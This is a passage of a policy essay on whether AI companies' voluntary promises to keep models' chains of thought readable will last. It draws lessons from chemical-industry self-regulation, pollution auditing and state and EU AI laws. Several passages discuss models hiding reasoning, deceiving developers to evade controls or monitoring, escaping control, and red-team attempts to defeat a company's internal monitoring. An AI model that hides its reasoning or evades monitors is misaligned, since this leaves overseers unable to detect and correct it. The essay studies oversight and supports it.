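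In July he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement concerns speed, but a developer that accepts a disadvantage to keep its models' reasoning readable faces the same pressure. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Under that plan, the companies would work out rules that a law could later apply to everyone.

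#### Audits instead of arguments online

The policy writer Dean Ball used the Astra dispute to argue for legislation. People were arguing on social media about whether OpenAI had adopted neuralese, with almost no reliable information about the model's design. Ball compared this to settling questions about a public company's finances through angry posts instead of audited accounts. He wants independent, safety-minded experts to examine developers' design decisions and tell the government and the public candidly what they think. He thinks legislation should make such audits a permanent institution.

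Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, agreed that such audits were badly needed. He added that auditors would need deep access, possibly a lot of computing power, and the ability to keep up with events. Until they have these, he expects public argument to take the place of audits, with some of it badly informed even when people are careful and sincere.

The response to Pachocki's reply supports them. Pachocki said that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had feared something much worse, called this great news. Larsen had good reason to revise his view, but he was relying on the word of an executive at the company under suspicion. The exchange could have gone badly if that executive had been less trusted or less truthful.

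#### Assurance and the case for co-regulation

The idea that self-regulation needs outside partners is much older than the AI debate. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. He accepted that self-regulation has attractions. Its advocates say it is quick, flexible and cheap, and that people who know the industry write more practical rules, which can require more than the law does. But he concluded that the industry should share the work of regulating with government and with outside groups that could check on it.

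Much of Gunningham's reasoning is about why firms fail to cooperate. Some are free riders, but others would gladly do their share and hold back only because they can't be sure everyone else will. Gunningham calls this second case an assurance problem. It is easier to solve than free riding, because reliable information about the other firms may be enough.

Suppose membership in a respected club is worth 2 more units to each of the four developers, as long as all four belong. Staying then brings each developer 4 units and leaving brings 3, so none wants to leave if the others stay. But a developer that expects the other three to leave would give up 2 units to get 1 back by staying, so it leaves too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect one another to do.

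That confidence can come from outside checks but not from companies' reports on themselves. Gunningham compares self-reporting to letting students grade their own exams. He also argues that moral pressure alone will not sustain a program, because some firms will break the agreement, and each one that does weakens it for the rest. A government can compel those firms to comply in ways a trade body can't.

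The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed could be a compromise of this kind. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. If an AI body copied the private structure without the government oversight and the membership requirement, developers could choose whether to join.

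#### What if the law never comes?

As a bridge to law, the promises are useful only if a law is coming, which is doubtful in the United States. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap until federal legislation passes, but President Trump opposes such legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI.

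Mowshowitz accepts that government action would be best but thinks it will come too slowly, so some voluntary action has to come first. That is a reason for developers to make promises now, and to include numbers and outside checks in them, since the promises may have to last for years and may never be replaced.

### Competition will wear the promises down

Economists who doubt voluntary programs usually start with opportunism, which means taking advantage of others when they can't see or punish it. Lenox sorts firms into four groups: leaders join a program and do what it requires, laggards join but don't do what it requires, loners improve their conduct without joining, and free riders neither join nor improve.

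He also doubts that trade associations can deal with laggards. Many exist mainly to lobby for their members and depend on those members' voluntary support, so they are reluctant to police them. The Frontier Model Forum is also an industry body that its largest members founded.

Disclosure can backfire too. Lenox warns that activists may target a firm because it is large and visible, or because it has published enough for them to scrutinize, and miss worse firms that stayed quiet. A rival that watched the reaction to OpenAI's figures on Astra might reasonably decide to measure less.

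#### Why a little recurrent depth may become a lot

Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to recurrent depth. He believes OpenAI uses only a little of it in Astra, partly to protect the chain of thought. But he argues that if more depth makes models better, low depth is unlikely to be a stable equilibrium, in which no company can gain by changing course alone. A developer at twice GPT-4's depth could gain by going to three times GPT-4's depth. Its rivals would then have a reason to follow, and the next increase would seem just as small.

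Others raised parts of the same worry in September. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles expected OpenAI to keep using the technique more because he saw no obvious place to stop. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thought that other companies would soon find it and might care less about monitoring. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, warned that once a company had moved away from models that think in ordinary language, going back would be very expensive. If so, a single lapse could do lasting damage.

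Mowshowitz also responds to the argument that developers themselves need to monitor their models. He says a company's own benefit from monitoring is only part of the total benefit. In the example with four developers, a company's own benefit covers half the cost. He expects companies to preserve some readability but still give up too much.

His argument depends on much greater depth producing better models at a bearable cost, which outsiders can't yet confirm. Some observers thought training difficulties would limit depth. If the gains run out early, depth could stay low even if no one promises to limit it.

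#### The pressure to move quickly

Promises to hold back also have to hold up under pressure from investors and politics. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said in September that AI development needed to slow down. The obstacles to a slowdown were competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for potentially record stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026.

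Gunningham described a similar pressure inside chemical companies. Markets judge firms on short-term results, and firms judge their managers the same way. He cites a 1991 survey of executives at 98 large US corporations about what kept their companies from doing better on health, safety and the environment. The most common answer, given by 53%, was the emphasis on short-term profit.

Even the people calling for restraint feel pressure to keep up with competitors. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on automating AI research because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on the same day as figures showing that its researchers now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own.

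Repeated cooperation is harder to sustain in such a race because it depends on developers caring about the gains from later models. A company that expects the next model or two to settle who leads has a d close to zero, so the threat of losing future cooperation hardly matters to it.

#### Codes that delay regulation

Some critics think an industry code can do harm even if a few members follow it, because it takes the pressure off lawmakers. Potoski and Prakash call this the preemption perspective. Firms set up a program to show they can regulate themselves, and people who might have demanded a law come to believe someone is dealing with the problem. Governments can do the same, as when the George W. Bush administration set up voluntary programs on global warming in place of mandatory rules. Gunningham quotes the criminologist John Braithwaite, who wrote that self-regulation sometimes gives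 a government "an excuse for not doing its job".

A code that succeeds in this way can also remove the reason for following it. Lenox cites research showing that some firms will join a program as long as membership costs them less than the regulation they would otherwise face. As an invented example, suppose membership costs 2 units, regulation would cost 10, and firms see an even chance of regulation if their program fails. The expected cost of regulation is 5, so joining is cheaper. If the program reassures lawmakers enough to lower that chance to one in ten, the expected cost falls to 1, which is less than the cost of membership, and a firm that considers only these costs should stop complying.

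The White House accord fits parts of this pattern. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, the companies signed as calls for tighter guardrails grew. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and continued to oppose legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself could reduce the risks.

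Timing alone doesn't reveal a motive. Trump opposed legislation anyway, so the accord may have delayed nothing. A company that only wanted to put off regulation would hardly let its chief scientist use its website to publish a call for mandatory limits. Potoski and Prakash add that the preemption perspective can't explain why environmental groups, which often criticize industry, set up voluntary programs too. Both scholars care more about what a program does than why its founders started it, and a program that begins as a delaying tactic can become serious over time.

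### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether promises need formal penalties. Potoski and Prakash describe a school of thought that relies on professional norms, passed on by people who know one another. AI research looks well suited to this. When the first report on Astra's design came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, and Pachocki responded publicly within about four hours. The outcry hurt OpenAI without any formal penalty, but it began with a leak. Lenox doubts that informal pressure keeps bad members out of a program, and Gunningham thinks some firms will defect unless something stronger backs up that pressure.

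Clubs and laws both need a way to check compliance, and only someone with access to a company can tell whether it graded a model's reasoning during training. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready. She argues that AI companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If she is right, a law passed now would face much the same problem as a voluntary code.

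Another point of dispute is whether AI developers share a reputation. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, the leading developers have a strong reason to police the others, as US nuclear operators did when they founded their own safety institute. If people can tell the companies apart, each still has a reason to behave well, but less reason to spend money improving a rival. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both possibilities. It added to demands for restraint across the industry, but the class action that Duball describes names OpenAI.

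In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo compare voluntary agreements between companies, national policies and international agreements. They argue that the choice depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with the benefit to society. A voluntary agreement might be enough if the tax is small, because companies would gain little by cheating, but a large tax would tempt even those that signed in good faith. Since nobody yet knows how large the tax is, they recommend steps that make sense either way. They want developers to publish monitorability results, governments to prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers to look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs.

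People who predict whether the promise will last often have different promises in mind. Wang wants to rule out a type of model design, while Carroll wants limits on how far monitorability can fall. OpenAI's existing rule covers only how it trains its models. Some of its staff, including Joshua Achiam, doubt that readable text is the right thing to protect. Mowshowitz's argument about small steps applies most strongly to a promise with no numerical limit, because a company can take each step without clearly breaking the promise.

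## Do voluntary programs work without penalties?

The US chemical industry ran a large self-regulation program for a decade without expelling any member for breaking its rules. During that time, federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the program. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members, a comparison that is rarely possible, and their results are some of the best evidence on whether a voluntary program needs penalties.

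### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the program that Gunningham studied, grew out of a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. The biggest companies concluded that they could not restore trust individually, and in October 1989 their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

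Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbors. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

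Each company graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the scores knew how any one company was doing. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it never did.

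Some scholars thought the program could work without penalties. Chief executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, and the association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press the others to improve and teach them better methods. Skeptics expected companies to join for the protection and then do little.

### How King and Lenox tested the program

King and Lenox studied emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

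King and Lenox weighted the pounds of each chemical released, because a simple total would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the government's thresholds for reporting a spill, which are one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

They also had to allow for what a plant made and how big it was. For every narrow branch of the industry and every year, they estimated the emissions E* to expect from a plant of size s, measured mainly by its number of employees:

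E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus E*, put on a standard scale. A positive score means the plant is dirtier than others of its size in the same industry. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, with more weight on plants that produce more.

#### Who joined

Large companies, well-known companies and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognized.) This fits the idea that companies join when the industry's reputation matters most to them. But companies with high relative emissions and companies in the dirtier branches of the industry were also more likely to belong, which is adverse selection. This did not get worse with time. Companies that joined after 1990 looked much like the existing members,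 and there was no sign of clean companies leaving to protect their reputations.

#### How fast members improved

King and Lenox found no evidence that the program cleaned up the dirty companies it attracted. From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members with similar characteristics. The yearly difference was small (0.045 on a scale where the standard deviation among companies was 0.8), but it was unlikely to be due to chance.

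They then compared each company only with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between companies, such as an old factory or a careful accountant. The estimate stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the program did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

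The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1989, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention toward companies outside it.

The figures could be misleading if members filled in their emissions reports more carefully than other companies. Members would then have looked dirtier in 1990 than they really were, and would have had fewer easy reductions left to make. The statistical models also accounted for only a small part of the differences in how fast companies improved.

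### Pollution got worse, but accidents fell

That left open whether membership slowed companies down or whether slow companies had chosen to join, a problem economists call self-selection. Two economists addressed it with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study.

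A company with one plant in Ohio and five elsewhere makes a single decision about membership for all six. Conditions at the other five may lead it to join, so the Ohio plant becomes a member for reasons that have little to do with conditions there. The economists used the characteristics of such sister plants to predict membership, then used the predictions to compare pollution. They also tried a different predictor, which combined whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed with how common membership was in its branch of the industry. A firm that joined the association in 1985, for example, can't have done so to hide behind Responsible Care, which began in 1989.

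They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of ordinary progress. The estimate assumes that trouble at some of a company's plants doesn't mean the company is badly run everywhere. If it does, the method will attribute the effects of bad management to the program.

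The same economists found much better results on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69.3%. When they matched member plants with non-member plants that had seemed as likely to join, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. They still put the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

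A likely reason a program without penalties would prevent explosions but not pollution is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies therefore have their own reason to follow good advice on preventing explosions. By the same logic, an AI developer that faces no penalties may keep its models' reasoning readable where that serves its own business, but not where it mainly protects outsiders.

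### The industry's reply and the reform

The association's staff said they worked with lagging members to improve their performance. This makes some sense, since a dirty plant doesn't stop polluting when its owner leaves a trade body. Nash adds that King and Lenox looked only at toxic releases, while the codes covered much more. She describes research on 16 mid-sized member companies, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the firms that carried their chemicals. The member companies' relations with neighbors also improved. Within the plants, though, the effect varied greatly, and some companies said they had only documented their existing practices.

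The association was also becoming stricter. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to carry out all the practices, and it began reporting lagging companies to a board committee. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly, and in 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with them.

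In an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King recalls that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then replaced the program's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline companies that did not comply. From 2005, every member had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King says his later research found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He partly credits the reforms to his own work, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but he had been one of the program's harshest critics.

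Responsible Care may have achieved its original purpose of protecting the chemical industry's reputation long before the reform. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical firms after the program began. King and Lenox had warned that a trade body could serve its members by improving their reputation without reducing pollution. Fishermen who overfish soon run out of fish, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation. Similarly, an AI developer's monitoring program could reassure customers for years before anyone discovered that it no longer caught many problems.

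### What expulsion does to membership

Evidence from other industries suggests that the threat of expulsion affects which firms join. Lenox summarizes a 2003 study in which he and Nash compared four trade-association programs, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. At least one program attracted the more polluting firms, while another attracted cleaner ones. The programs that avoided attracting the more polluting firms had a record of expelling members that broke the rules, and the others did not. Lenox and Nash offered the threat of expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation, since the four programs differ in many other ways.

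The National Association of Chemical Distributors has suspended and expelled companies that did not meet its requirements. Distributors buy chemicals from manufacturers, then store and deliver them. In 1992 the association suspended several companies for missing the deadline for a self-assessment, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. It expelled nine more after they refused on-site audits, which it had voted to require in 1998.

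These penalties were for refusing inspection, which is much easier to prove than poor performance. The association also kept the expelled companies' names secret, so the public could not have punished them. Distributors accepted the rules largely because their suppliers had left them little choice. Responsible Care required the big chemical manufacturers to check on their distributors, and one strict audit was less trouble than possibly facing a different inspection from every supplier.

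The American ski industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Slopes program in 2000 without specific environmental standards, outside oversight or sanctions for poor performance. In *Is Greener Whiter?* (2004), Rivera and de Leon examined the program's early years in western states. Ski areas under more pressure from federal and state agencies were more likely to join, yet participants tended to have lower environmental ratings than nonparticipants. The ratings came from environmental groups, whose priorities may have differed from those of the program's designers. Although the correlation doesn't show that joining made any ski area worse, the program did not single out the greenest ones.

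### When the penalty is a law that doesn't exist yet

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the fear of legislation leads firms to restrain themselves. In the model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay to organize a political campaign. If it does, both sides lobby over a compulsory standard. Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting just enough pollution that it is no longer worth its cost to the public.

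Suppose, hypothetically, that a law would force firms to make a cut of 10 units, each worth 1 to the public, and that campaigning for the law costs the public 4. If firms do nothing, the public will campaign, because it would gain 10. If firms voluntarily cut 7, the public won't campaign, because the law would add only 3. Both sides then do better than under the law, since the public gains 7 instead of a net 6 and firms make a smaller cut.

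Suppose campaigning now costs 8. A voluntary cut of 3 is then enough to keep the public from campaigning, because a law would add only 7. The firms still avoid regulation, but they cut less than half as much as before. Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for the model in data on toxic releases, which firms reduced more where conservation groups had more members.

In this model, President Trump's opposition to AI legislation has the same effect as a more expensive campaign, so developers should make weaker promises. The model also assumes that the public can see what firms are doing. But monitorability is hard to judge from outside, so a developer that only appears to keep its models readable could prevent a law just as effectively.

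Fear of a law may persuade companies to make a commitment without ensuring that they keep it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were the least likely to follow through.

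Regular inspection seems to help, while promises made under threat may be mostly symbolic. The Clean Air Act also gave inspectors legal requirements to enforce. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but could not replace it. AI developers in the United States have made promises about readable reasoning, but no comparable agency inspects them.

### What could penalize an AI developer

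If a developer promised readable reasoning and then released a model that did most of its thinking in internal numbers instead of text, expulsion from a trade body would probably hurt it very little. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations include no procedure for expulsion, and losing one of its few large members would hurt the Forum more than the member.

Competitors that tried to punish the company would also face antitrust risk. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Pitofsky warned that courts would not accept self-regulation "designed to exclude innovative rivals". A developer with a faster and less readable design would claim to be such a rival. But Pitofsky thought that overly rigid antitrust rules should not block well-intended programs, and that clear and fair procedures help prevent abuse. A published test that applied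 to every member would be easier to defend in court than a vote by a company's competitors.

Customers could do more. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known businesses impose them on their trading partners, as the chemical manufacturers did with distributors. Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that their main suppliers would need certification under the ISO 14001 environmental standard. A bank could similarly refuse to buy AI agents without recent monitorability results. But most businesses have less leverage over AI developers than Dow and ExxonMobil had over chemical distributors, because only a few companies sell leading AI models. Governments and the largest corporate customers are better placed to insist on such results.

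Insurers could charge more to cover agents that nobody can monitor. To set a price, they would need a common measure of monitorability, which developers don't yet have. Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate how much an unreadable model raises the chance of a serious accident.

Employees may have the most direct power, since they are hard to replace and some of them know whether a training run graded the model's reasoning. They can quit or tell people, but they also have a lot to lose. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that Anthropic's stock market listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion and left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each.

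The same listing shows that investors may not object much. They bought the shares even though Anthropic had warned in its filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Securities law can punish a company for misleading investors about a risk, but disclosing the risk gives the company some protection if things go wrong. Such a warning could therefore make unreadable models legally safer to sell.

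### What the laws can enforce

With Congress at an impasse, Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that the states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to act in its place. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have done so. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares their laws, which center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws mostly let developers decide what to promise, then attach consequences to those promises.

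#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

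SB 53 doesn't mention chains of thought, so whether it protects them depends on where a company writes its promise. If OpenAI put its rule against grading a model's reasoning in the framework that the law requires it to follow, breaking the rule, even by accident, could be a violation. That requirement doesn't cover a rule that appears only in a blog post or system card.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, wherever the company makes them. If OpenAI, whose safety cases rely on monitorability, knowingly exaggerated how well it could monitor a dangerous model, it might well violate the ban. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely promised to keep its models' reasoning readable and changed its mind a year later would have broken a promise without having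 made a false statement.

A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This makes it harder for a developer to weaken its commitments quietly, but it can still do so publicly. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One such choice is how much detail the state will expect when a company's framework relies on monitoring.

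Incident reports have a different weakness, because developers can only report what they notice. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that can't read its model's reasoning is less likely to notice this deception. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require reports without specifying what evidence developers must keep. A company could report a break-in on time and have no record of the reasoning that led to it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues more broadly that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that better capabilities don't justify this.

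#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows the California model. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. As in California, the state has much less to enforce on monitorability if a company leaves it out of its framework.

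#### The European Union

The European rules come closest to covering readable reasoning. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on all providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it another way. For each such model, signatories send the EU's AI Office the kind of report Constantin described. The code's examples of information that bears on whether safety measures work include a chain of thought that has become less legible to people.

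The code's wording matters for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which wrote legibly but could do much more without writing. A report limited to legibility might show few problems with such a model, but the code's broader wording appears to call for a report on whether monitoring still works, which would have to cover unwritten reasoning too.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two days before those powers began, Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

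The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires providers to state in their frameworks who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. Those people must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company that treated a limit like OpenAI's as part of its risk management should therefore be able to name who decides when a model has crossed it.

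Even so, the EU does not forbid opaque models. A provider could report that its new model was much harder to monitor and argue that other safeguards made up for it. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office still depends partly on the companies' own definitions of safety. Providers also don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. She proposes listing these choices publicly without dictating what they should be.

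Laws that enforce a company's own commitments give it a reason to word them vaguely and to publish them in a blog post instead of its safety framework. Regulators or large customers could overcome this by asking for numerical limits. If OpenAI then added a limit to its framework on how much monitorability a model could lose, releasing a model that exceeded it would violate SB 53. OpenAI could avoid the violation by changing the framework first, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

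## Does outside verification make promises hold?

A numerical limit constrains a company only if someone reliable takes the measurement. Responsible Care's members graded themselves for years, but outside auditors can be unreliable too. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that outside auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat routinely filed false reports. Their experiment showed that changing how the auditors were hired and paid could prevent much of the false reporting.

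### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit regular audits. A private auditor visits the plant, samples its smoke and wastewater, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator, which can order the plant to close. Under the usual arrangement, the plant chose the auditor, bargained over the fee and paid it. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, and one who never reported any could save money by not measuring properly.

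The economists worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the usual arrangement. For the other group, they assigned auditors to plants at random, so that no plant could choose a lenient one, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

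Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

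The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

Rechecking even a fifth of the work can deter a lot of cheating. If an auditor falsifies the readings at ten plants, and each plant has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

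Because the economists introduced most of the changes together, they could not measure exactly how much each one contributed. They tested inspection frequency separately in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Government inspectors visited a random set of Gujarat's plants more than twice as often as the others and cited more violations. But the inspectors were no more likely to find the worst polluters. Average emissions did not fall significantly, so the extra visits did much less than giving auditors a reason to tell the truth.

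### Certificates and factory inspections

Firms also choose and pay their own auditors under ISO 14001, the environmental standard that some carmakers required of their suppliers. Even so, certification seems to have done some good. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past emissions, past compliance and the possibility that better facilities had chosen to seek certification.

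This is a better record than Responsible Care had before it introduced outside certification. Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001's enforcement weak because it requires outside audits but doesn't make firms publish the results. The audits may work despite the conflict of interest because compliance is fairly easy to check. ISO 14001 requires a management system with written procedures, staff training and targets that the firm chooses, and an auditor can see whether these exist. It doesn't limit pollution. The facilities in the study were also subject to government inspections.

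A similar certificate for AI developers could confirm that a company monitors its agents, assigns people to review the alerts and keeps records of what they decide. It would not show whether the monitor could still detect misbehavior, because a developer could follow these procedures well even after the chains of thought had stopped containing anything useful.

Inspections of clothing, toy and electronics factories provide more evidence on what makes auditors report violations. Multinational brands pay for many of these inspections because a scandal at a supplier can damage their reputations. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 inspections. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had inspected the same factory before, if their team had less experience or training, if the team was all male, or if the supplier, rather than the buyer,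 paid for the inspection.

These are correlations, and a supplier that pays for its own inspection may simply run a better factory. But the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, which assigned plants to the new rules at random. The result on repeat visits is harder to apply to AI, because an evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains its models. A sensible compromise would be to keep the same organization but rotate the people it sends.

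### What an auditor of readable reasoning would need

An auditor would first need the raw chains of thought, because a clean summary can conceal reasoning that has become garbled or very short. Davies and Bearman point out that the main measures of monitorability all use the raw text, so outsiders without access to it can't reproduce a developer's scores.

Reading the text would not be enough to audit a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. The auditor would also need details of the model's design, such as how many times it repeats its layers and whether it can feed its internal state back in as input without converting it to text.

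Training records matter most for OpenAI's firmest promise, its rule against grading the reasoning. Davies and Bearman scored possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on how well an outsider could verify them. Disclosure of training pressure on the chain of thought got a 1, the lowest score, although they call such pressure the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. They also rate this information highly sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish it. An outsider who reads only what OpenAI publishes has almost no way to check whether the company keeps this rule.

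An auditor with access to a company's training records could check whether any runs had graded the model's reasoning, but looking at a few runs would not be enough. Suppose five of a company's 200 runs accidentally graded the reasoning. An auditor who examines 20 at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five. OpenAI already has software that searches its runs for this fault, so an auditor might do better to test the software, for example by planting the fault in a small practice run and seeing whether the software flags it.

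Finally, the auditor would need tests that other people can repeat. Davies and Bearman write that developers' disclosures mostly rely on private evaluations and settings, which outsiders struggle to replicate. The test data OpenAI released in April helps, but a developer can train a model to do well on a public test, either deliberately or by accident if the questions end up in the training data. An auditor could keep some of the questions private and change them between models.

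The monitor in the test also has to resemble the one in daily use. Davies and Bearman want developers to report any important differences between them. They don't address whether the monitor covers everything it should, but they note that exercises such as METR's attempts to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring have found gaps in coverage. A company could therefore publish a high detection score while leaving much of its agents' activity unmonitored.

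### Reporting opaque serial depth

Developers are reluctant to reveal how they design their models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have them instead report opaque serial depth, which measures how much a model can compute without writing readable text. Developers can do this without revealing how their designs work.

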